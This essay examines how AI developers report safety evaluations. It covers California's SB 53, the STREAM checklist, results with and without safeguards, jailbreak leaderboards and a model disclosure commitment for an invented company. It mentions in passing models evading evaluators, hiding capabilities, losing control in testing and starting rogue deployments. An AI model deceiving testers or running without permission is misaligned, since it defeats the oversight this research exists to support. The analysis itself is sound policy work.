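Each precise promise a developer makes adds to the risk. Suppose a careful developer sets itself ten deadlines a year and has a 5% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. It has about a 40% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95^10). On average it will miss half a deadline a year, so its annual penalties will average at most $500,000, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The prospect of a lawsuit and headlines about breaking a safety law probably gives its lawyers a stronger reason to remove the deadlines.

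The evidence so far is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "the baseline legal requirements" and continues to use its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where it goes further than the law requires. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that its assessments "may take place" throughout a model's life and that most of its loss-of-control tiers "may evolve substantially". Anthropic likewise published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Companies that separate their legal and voluntary commitments can still make ambitious promises, but those promises are then harder to enforce.

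The companies have an innocent explanation for writing one document for regulators and another for engineers, which is that both groups may find separate documents easier to use. A law has its own definitions and thresholds, and the EU asks for risk categories that California does not. OpenAI also gives a reasonable scientific excuse for hedging on loss of control, since there is no established way to measure that risk.

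Companies were also writing vague frameworks before the law threatened them with fines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores depend on written commitments, so a company could score badly and still behave carefully.

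Companies could also be more precise, since one that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 should make this easier to notice, because large developers now have to publish and justify every material change. The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in the framework the law requires or elsewhere. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed its Preparedness Framework, the attorney general could sue, though OpenAI would have a defence if it had made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

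The incentive is strongest where the law relies entirely on the company's own wording, and weaker where the law itself sets the requirement, because a developer can't redraft the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents or the duty to publish by the time of deployment. California could treat internal use the same way by removing the option of "another reasonable schedule". It could also require developers to state the results of specific kinds of test instead of letting them decide what a summary should contain. The EU Code already does more of this, but mostly for reports that the public never sees.

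### What the public loses when only officials read the report

There is a good case for confidentiality. A developer can give officials details of a biological weapons test or a security flaw that it could not safely publish. It may also be more candid if its competitors will not read the report. The legislature justified SB 53's public records exemption by noting that releasing incident reports and internal assessments could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials can also use the random samples in an EU model report to check a developer's scoring, which few readers of a system card can do.

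The drawback is that nobody else can check the officials. Researchers could count the overdue American drug trials only because the registry is public. If a developer sends California its internal-use summary three months late, or never sends it, no outsider will know. The deadline therefore works only if the office notices and the attorney general acts.

Officials may also lack the time or expertise to find a weak argument. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Even METR, with its access to staff and internal data, needed about 11 weeks for one section of an Anthropic report. The office receives only a summary, and if that summary is misleading about the evidence, no outside specialist will be able to point this out.

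Regulators may not receive everything they ask for either. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other attacks. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. The public learned only from the state's lawsuit that OpenAI had lost control more than 80 times during testing. Most of those incidents were probably not serious enough for SB 53 to require OpenAI to report them.

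From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about the incidents it hears of. If a developer reported an incident on 17 January 2026, the public could wait 349 days for this information. Only a few companies train models of this size, so the office may have to leave out most details to keep the companies anonymous. If it received three reports in a year and described one as an attack by hundreds of agents on another AI company, readers would know which developer it concerned.

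Employees can fill some of the gap. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers. But the protection doesn't cover telling a journalist, and the law also exempts these reports from public records requests.

Much of what outsiders need isn't sensitive. California could publish when each developer's summary was due and when it arrived, without revealing anything about the models. The EU's AI Office could do the same for model reports and their six-monthly updates. Outsiders could then count the late reports, as they do for drug trials, and ask the companies why they were late.

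## How complete published reports are

California's SB 53 sets when a large developer must publish a summary of its test results, but largely leaves the developer to decide how much the summary should contain. A report can therefore be on time and still be of little use. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out soon enough to meet a 30-day deadline, but it had only a brief section on safety tests. Readers need a list of what belongs in a report to judge whether it is complete. Researchers have written such a list for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and have used it to score reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

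### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The STREAM checklist has 28 criteria for reporting such a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set them out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, having revised them after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria apply to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). Further criteria would be needed for red-teaming and for uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

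| Group | What the developer should report | What readers cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The danger the test is meant to detect, the scores that would confirm it or rule it out, and an example question with an answer | Whether a high score matters for any real attack |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | Whether the score is precise and the grading reliable |
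| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques for drawing out the model's best performance | Whether a low score means a weak model or a weak attempt |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether chance could explain the difference between two models |
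| Baseline performance (5) | How people did on the same test and who they were, or another comparison if human scores are not feasible | Whether 60% is the level of a student or of an expert |
| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the near future, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements | Whether the developer could have reached a different conclusion |

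Not every criterion applies to every test. If software grades the answers, for example, the developer has no human graders to describe.

A developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum of a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. For thresholds, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To get the full point, the developer must also give the scores, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. It does not have to pre-register the scores.

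The groups depend on each other. In one of STREAM's sample answers, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. A model that would get 65% of such questions right in the long run has about a 19% chance of scoring below 60% on a 50-question test and wrongly passing as harmless. With 500 questions, the chance is under 1%. A reader who knows the threshold but not the number of questions can't tell how much to trust the result.

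STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a high score is no evidence that a model is safe. A developer could get full marks for a useless test by describing it well enough for readers to see that it is useless.

A developer also gets credit only for what it puts in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit for a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues sensibly want readers to find all the evidence in one place, but this means a developer can score low because it didn't repeat public information as well as because it kept information secret.

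### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025 Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write the STREAM checklist, published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of them scored the reporting separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent their scores to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

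| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long written answers on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, on virology and on knowledge related to weapons | 5 of 19 (26%) |

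The researchers used the Gemini report of 27 June 2025. It was dated three months after the model's release and still left out most of what the checklist requires.

Each company also reported some things that the others left out. At least one of the three reports gave at least part of the information for 16 of 23 criteria (70%), and all of it for eight of those. Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out a detail when a competitor has already published the same kind of detail. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human expert scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

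Gemini would have looked much more capable if Google had included the missing human scores. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved somewhat but not how it compared with human experts. When the three researchers added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six multiple-choice tests and may have equalled them on the other three. The virology comparison is biased in Gemini's favour, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

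OpenAI's report shows how a test's format can hide progress. On a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, but OpenAI could still have told readers how the easier format might affect the scores, as it did for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

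Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not show any of them. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. The small number of questions also makes scores imprecise, since a score near 50% would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No report showed an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated specifically what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion.

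The last of these gaps is the most serious. If no plausible score would have changed the company's conclusion, readers learn little from the model's passing. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each test, and OpenAI set some thresholds internally, but readers still didn't know what combination of results would have raised the risk rating. Companies can reply that they weigh all the evidence together and can't reduce that judgement to a formula. Reed and his colleagues accept this, and suggest that a company publish in advance a list of results that would probably signal a higher risk, which it could revise as it learned more.

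There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. The researchers applied their own standard to reports published before it, so the companies could not have followed it. Only one researcher did the first assessment of the Gemini report, and the group thought reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. They also picked unusually open companies, so the typical report in 2025 was probably worse.

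Reports have become longer since then. Google's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages, and the researchers already thought in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed. But a long report can still lack an example question or a human baseline, so scoring the new reports against the same checklist would measure their completeness better than counting pages.

### Results with and without safeguards

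STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active during a test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that developers should test each model with and without safeguards and disclose both results.

The pre-mitigation result estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. An attacker might find a jailbreak, steal the weights, or remove the model's refusals through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough skill can retrain the model. The post-mitigation result measures how well the safeguards withstand the attacks testers tried. Someone may later find a better attack, so Bowen and colleagues regard this result as a minimum estimate of the harm an attacker could do.

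Together, the two results point to different decisions.

| | The model usually refuses harmful requests | The model often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | The risk is low, and even publishing the weights is probably safe. | Release may be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model. |
| **Dangerous capability found** | The developer may be able to offer the model through a controlled service, but must protect the weights and must not publish them. | The developer should not release the model in any form until it has stronger safeguards. |

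Readers need results for both dangerous capabilities and refusals to know which combination a model has. A developer that finds no dangerous capabilities may not test refusals, and may then discover that they don't work only after it has built a model with dangerous capabilities. If a developer reports only that its model reliably refuses dangerous requests, outsiders can't tell how much damage a theft of the weights would do.

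Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models rarely refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of dangerous requests the model complied with |
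|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If the limit for a dangerous capability is 60% accuracy, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom right cell, o1 in the bottom left, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the top left. If the limit is 80%, none of the four has a dangerous capability, though GPT-4o's refusals still need work. The conclusion about GPT-4o depends on where the developer sets the limit, which is a good reason to set it before testing.

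Readers who see only one kind of result also get an incomplete comparison of the models. If a model is as likely to answer requests it would get right as those it would get wrong, then on these figures o1 would give correct help with about 9% of dangerous requests (0.725 × 0.125) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 7%. The two look about equally safe with safeguards in place, but without them the figures would be about 73% and 55%.

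With only 39 requests, the standard error for the three models at 10–15% is about 5 points, so chance could explain any differences among them, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between them and GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues present the study as an illustration, not a verdict on the models. Answering chemistry questions is far easier than making a weapon, and developers have since replaced all four models.

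A review of company reports found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards, along with details of its methods. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which said it had not detected a "meaningful uplift" for malicious users. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but did not say how often they still refused. Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. For example, a model that knows 80% of the answers but refuses a quarter of the questions scores 60%.

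One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument that its model is safe. If the model can't help with a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses, and its ability matters less if it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the results should also help companies and governments plan for the next model. This reply is persuasive for any developer that expects its next model to be more capable, but the objection is stronger for a company that has stopped training new models.

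Security is another worry, because a developer may have to create a version of its model that never refuses for testing, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this. A developer that already makes such a version for its own tests adds little risk by publishing a score. They concede that their proposal mainly addresses misuse. If a model deceives its testers about what it can do, both results may miss the danger.

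### What a developer can justifiably withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of biological tests private, and both STREAM and Bowen et al. allow for this. The table combines suggestions from both.

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about weapons | They could help an attacker or end up in training data | One question with the dangerous parts blacked out, and a note on whether it is typical |
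| The techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | They could help attackers or competitors | As full a description as is safe, and a statement from an outside body that has seen the rest |
| Exact scores on a sensitive test | They could reveal too much about what the model can do | Whether the model crossed a stated threshold |
| Full methods and results too dangerous to publish | They could help someone misuse the model | A summary written by a government institute that has seen everything |

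STREAM does not penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if the report confirms that an independent body, such as an AI security institute, has received them. The report must also include a relevant statement from that body. The developer still judges what is too sensitive to publish, but an outsider must be willing to vouch for what it left out. This makes it harder for the developer to falsely claim that details are too dangerous to publish than it would be with an ordinary redaction.

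Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold is a cruder solution. If the threshold is 60%, scores of 20% and 59% look the same. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" had the same problem. A developer could instead give a range, such as 50–60%, which would tell an attacker little more but would warn everyone else that the next model might cross the threshold.

None of these reasons normally applies to the number of questions, the model version, the margin of error or the scores of human experts. Knowing that a test had 33 questions, for example, is unlikely to help an attacker.

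### How many releases have any published results

Many models are released with no published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. The second and third rows of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

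| What the public could find | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

A disclosure counted only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a company had tested its models or trained them to be safe did not count. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) cites a public document in which DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. A customer cannot learn from that statement how a particular DeepSeek model performed.

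The method makes the percentage lower than it would be for flagship models alone. SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's results toward its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests for only the largest would therefore get 10%, but it would get 100% if it had released only that size. The firm warned against ranking developers by their percentages because developers name and divide their releases differently. The count also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, two years before companies such as Google promised the White House that they would publish reports.

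The firm also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how companies count their versions. The researchers looked only at public material, so companies may have run such tests privately. But outsiders who want to know whether those models are dangerous have to test them themselves.

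The timing of evaluation results matters especially for models with published weights. If a developer finds a problem after launch, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

Chinese developers face less legal pressure to publish than those in California or the EU. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish risks based on a model's capabilities. The country's latest AI Safety Governance Framework warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities, but it imposes no duties based on capability.

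SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably do better, since they publish reports for many of their major models. The same method would also show gaps in their reporting on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) compares companies in several countries, using expert judgement instead of a count of releases. It found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Even so, one reviewer complained that companies usually left out a test's limitations and the reasoning that connects the test to a risk. STREAM's first group of criteria covers that reasoning.

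The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), came out in December and used evidence collected up to 8 November. It concluded that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency. Both editions came out before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the lowest-ranked companies may have improved since.

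### Testers who publish for themselves

Outside testers can fill some of these gaps, but their terms of access often limit what they may publish. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such testers amid doubts about the field's independence and the state of the science.

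The British government's AI Security Institute published results on four leading models in 2024 without naming the companies, as Bowen and colleagues note. Readers learned how well the safeguards on leading models worked in general, but customers could not tell which of the four to avoid. Most of the independent evaluations that Bowen and colleagues reviewed also covered only models with safeguards, possibly because companies did not give the testers any other version.

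Testers have more freedom with released models. Gray Swan, the startup whose tests of reward hacking and prompt injection show wide differences between models, now publishes results regularly. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result. By early December 2026 the site had reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. It also has a changelog and a page for reporting errors.

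This is close to a reporting commitment, but it has no deadline and does not specify which tests each model will get. The tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models, while its chemical and biological tests cover 54. Gray Swan may have good reasons for these differences, such as the cost of a test or a feature that a model lacks. A full list of planned tests would let readers see which results were still missing.

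The tracker's chemical and biological benchmarks measure whether safeguards withstand attack, so they help readers choose the column in the two-by-two table but not the row. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that they don't enter training data, but this prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

The scores also need careful reading because attackers can try more than once. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts against Terra, and a 91% chance in 20 attempts against Nemotron.

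Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it tests. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, and that 11 system cards for leading models mention its work. Gray Swan has raised $40 million from investors led by Wing VC and Madrona, at a valuation of $200 million. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company also sells software that blocks attacks on AI models, so alarming results could help it find customers.

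OpenAI's models do well in several of Gray Swan's tests, and readers may wonder whether these ties affected the results. The tracker has an independence policy, but the most useful evidence would come from a tester with no such ties to OpenAI. The non-profit FAR.AI, where Bowen and colleagues worked on their paper, provides some. In July 2026 it tested four models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology.

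| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The Gemini figures show why a report should describe how hard the testers tried. The expert-guided search found almost 13 times as many jailbreaks as the random search, using half as many attacks. A company that ran only the random search could truthfully report 18 jailbreaks and leave readers with far too favourable an impression.

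FAR.AI tested an older OpenAI model with different attacks, so its results cannot confirm any particular score on Gray Swan's tracker. But it also found OpenAI's safeguards much harder to break than some competitors', which makes it less likely that OpenAI's good scores are due to Gray Swan's goodwill.

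## What a full commitment would say, clause by clause

Gray Swan and FAR.AI mostly test models that the public can already use. Outsiders still depend on the developer for results on internal models, scores without safeguards, and anything that has to be published by launch day. To commit fully to publishing those results, a developer would have to settle all seven elements in writing. The draft below does this for an invented company, Larkfield. No real developer has adopted it, and its numbers, such as 25 employees or 30 days, are judgement calls.

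### The draft

1. Scope. We cover every model that anyone outside the company can use, and every model that more than 25 of our staff can use for work other than testing it. A model that qualifies once stays covered. We run every test on our public list before a model's release, within 30 days after it passes 25 staff users, and every six months while it is in use. We may add a test at any time. Before we drop one, we give 30 days' public notice with the reason, and we run the old test and its replacement on the same model.
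2. Trigger. We owe a report when a quarter ends, when we release a model, and when we make a serious finding. A release is the first day that anyone outside the company can use a model for anything other than testing it. A serious finding is a score past a threshold on the public list, or a model's entry into a computer system that we had not authorised it to enter.
3. Deadline. We publish a quarterly report within 30 days after the quarter ends. On release day we publish the model's scores, and within 14 days a full report. We publish a notice within 5 days of a serious finding and a full account within 45.
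4. Content. For each test we give the model version, the dates, the number of runs, the score with its margin of error, and the safeguards in force. We include unlisted tests of the same dangers, tests that found nothing, and tests that failed or that we abandoned, with the reason and the results so far. We may list a test as unfinished in one quarterly report but not in two running. For incidents, we give the dates of the event and its discovery, and the share of planted examples that our monitors caught.
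5. Withholding. We withhold a detail only if publishing it would help someone cause serious harm, expose personal or customer data, reveal a trade secret or spoil a test. We never withhold a result because it is unfavourable. We mark each gap where it occurs, name the ground, and state whether the gap affects our conclusion.
6. Outside check. A reviewer that has no other business with us gets the full text on the day we publish the public one. Within 30 days of each quarterly report, and of each full account of a serious finding, it publishes its opinion on whether the document is complete and the gaps are justified. It does not need our approval. Each quarter it also reruns two tests with fresh questions. If we part with a reviewer, we announce it within 5 days.
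7. Consequence. If we miss a date, our head of safety publishes the reason and a new date within 2 days, and we release no new model until the report is out. We give 100 days' public notice before we weaken this commitment. The old text applies to every report whose trigger falls within the notice period.

Each clause has a vague counterpart that would sound about as good in a press release.

| Element | Vague version | Checkable version | What an outsider can verify |
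|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Our most significant models" | Any model that outsiders or more than 25 staff use | Whether each public model has a report, but not how many staff use an internal one |
| Trigger | "At appropriate points in development" | The end of a quarter, the first outside use, or a score past a published threshold | The first two dates, but not when a test crossed a threshold |
| Deadline | "In a timely manner" | 30, 14 or 5 days | The number of days for quarterly and release reports |
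| Content | "Our key safety findings" | Every listed test, finished or not | Whether each test on the list has an entry |
| Withholding rule | "Where it is responsible to disclose" | Four grounds, with each gap marked | Where the gaps are and what the company gives as grounds |
| Outside check | "Employee-like access for experts" | A named reviewer that publishes within 30 days without approval | Who the reviewer is, its known business ties and the date of its opinion |
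| Consequence | "We will learn from any shortfall" | An explanation in 2 days, no release until the report is out, and 100 days' notice of changes | Nearly all of it |

Outsiders can most easily check the dates and the list of contents. For internal models, they have to rely on the reviewer or an employee willing to speak up.

### Models, tests and thresholds

The limit of 25 employees lets a few researchers try an early version without starting the testing period, but the period still starts long before a whole company depends on the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If more than 25 employees had been using the model for ordinary work from the start, Larkfield's rules would have required Anthropic to finish its listed tests at least 12 days before the announcement.

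Larkfield's six-month testing interval comes from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks policy for companies whose models are still well behind the best. Such a company starts with cheap benchmarks and publishes the scores with each release. Once a model passes a set score, the company runs a fuller evaluation. It repeats the fuller evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated.

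The template leaves its thresholds blank and gives reference scores next to them. On BioLP-Bench, a test of skill with laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. If Larkfield sets its threshold at 25% and then tests a model as good as o1, it has a serious finding to report. But if it sees the score first, it can set the threshold at 35% and report nothing unusual.

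A developer whose models are far from dangerous can list an easier version of a test to save money. A model that can't pass the easier version almost certainly can't pass the harder one. The developer can switch to the harder version when its models start to pass the easier one.

### Dates, and tests that came to nothing

METR's template commits a company to publishing a report on each full evaluation within two weeks. That period starts only when the company has both approved the report internally and deployed the model commercially. A manager could postpone the deadline by delaying approval, and the company would never have to report on a model it kept internal. Larkfield's 14 days start on release day, whether or not anyone has approved the report, and its quarterly reports cover internal models too.

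Large developers can manage calendar-based reporting on unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly could start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. METR chose both periods, so the timing did not depend on any company's launch plans.

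Results from abandoned tests are the easiest to lose. Staff may stop a test because the software broke, or because the early results looked bad and someone then found a reason to doubt the method. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart unless the company publishes its reason for stopping and the results up to that point. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, deals with this by having evaluators register a plan and justify every departure from it. Larkfield's public list also helps, because anyone can see when a listed test has no entry. If a plan has to stay secret, Larkfield could publish a hash of it.

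The draft requires versions, runs and margins of error because readers given only a verdict have no basis for disagreeing with it and can't tell whether the evaluator was thorough or favoured the developer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to read a report and form their own view without trusting its author's judgement on difficult questions. She also applies this to METR's own investigations.

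### Who may withhold what

At present, the burden of justification falls mostly on whoever wants to publish. According to the forum post *Total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. Larkfield's clause reverses this by having the company publish everything unless one of four grounds allows it to withhold something.

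The opposite default makes sense for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe, since nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is public. Larkfield can withhold such details immediately and defend the decision to its reviewer afterwards, but it still has to publish that it withheld something.

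METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report shows how a reviewer can judge redactions. METR read the redacted and unredacted versions and considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, properly marked and justified, but still recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. In response, Anthropic added details to the public text.

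In the industry-wide exercise, METR stated in one sentence that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A sentence like that would be useful to readers at the top of every report. But METR admits that it mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant, and that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Larkfield has to mark every gap because the people removing a detail may misjudge how much it matters.

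### Who checks

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what independence requires. The evaluator should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it, or take payment that depends on the findings. Companies should also protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and arrange funding that continues even if the report is unflattering.

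Anthropic's first embedded evaluator would probably fail this test. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture to the role and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture may still do careful work, and a large consultancy can supply more staff than a small non-profit. But readers will wonder whether it would risk the partnership over a critical finding. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

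Refusing payment doesn't remove all the pressure. METR takes none, yet it writes that its need for good relationships with companies affected its pilot. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it set a high bar for objecting to redactions. It also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had taken part and left, the public would not have known. This is why Larkfield has to announce when it stops working with a reviewer.

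Evaluators also disagree about what the reviewer should do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. Cotra thinks most companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for that, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. Both can be right, because "our models are safe" is impossible to verify, but a company that has to publish precise results will make claims a reviewer can check, such as "Wren 3 failed 12 of 1,000 prompts on 3 February". Larkfield's reviewer checks claims and produces new evidence, both on a small scale, so 30 days should be realistic. METR took far longer to review Anthropic's Risk Reports, but it was assessing a whole argument about risk.

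### Missed dates and weaker promises

METR's template names one person responsible for seeing that the evaluations happen, lets employees report breaches anonymously, and has an outside organisation audit compliance every year. These measures help only if the public hears about a failure, and the template does not commit the company to publishing the audit. Larkfield's head of safety has to explain a missed date within two days, without being asked.

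The ban on new releases gives managers a reason to care about a late report, but it has no effect if the company has no launch planned. A deposit like the one Kolt and colleagues suggest would cover that case.

Under the template, a committee approves changes to the policy at least two weeks before they take effect, but the company publishes them only on the day it adopts them, so only staff have time to object. Larkfield's 100-day notice period is longer than any quarter, so at least one quarterly report is always due under the old policy after the company announces a weaker one. If Anthropic had followed this rule when it changed its testing interval from three months to six, the public could have discussed the change before it took effect.

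### One quarter at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield releases a chatbot called Wren 3 in February. Its staff also use Heron, a more capable model that the company has no plans to release. The table shows what the public would learn between January and May if Larkfield used all the time the draft allows.

| Date | Inside the company | What Larkfield or its reviewer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | An old jailbreak test no longer separates good models from bad ones | Notice that Larkfield will drop the test, with the reason and the replacement |
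| 18 January | Heron gets its 26th staff user | Nothing |
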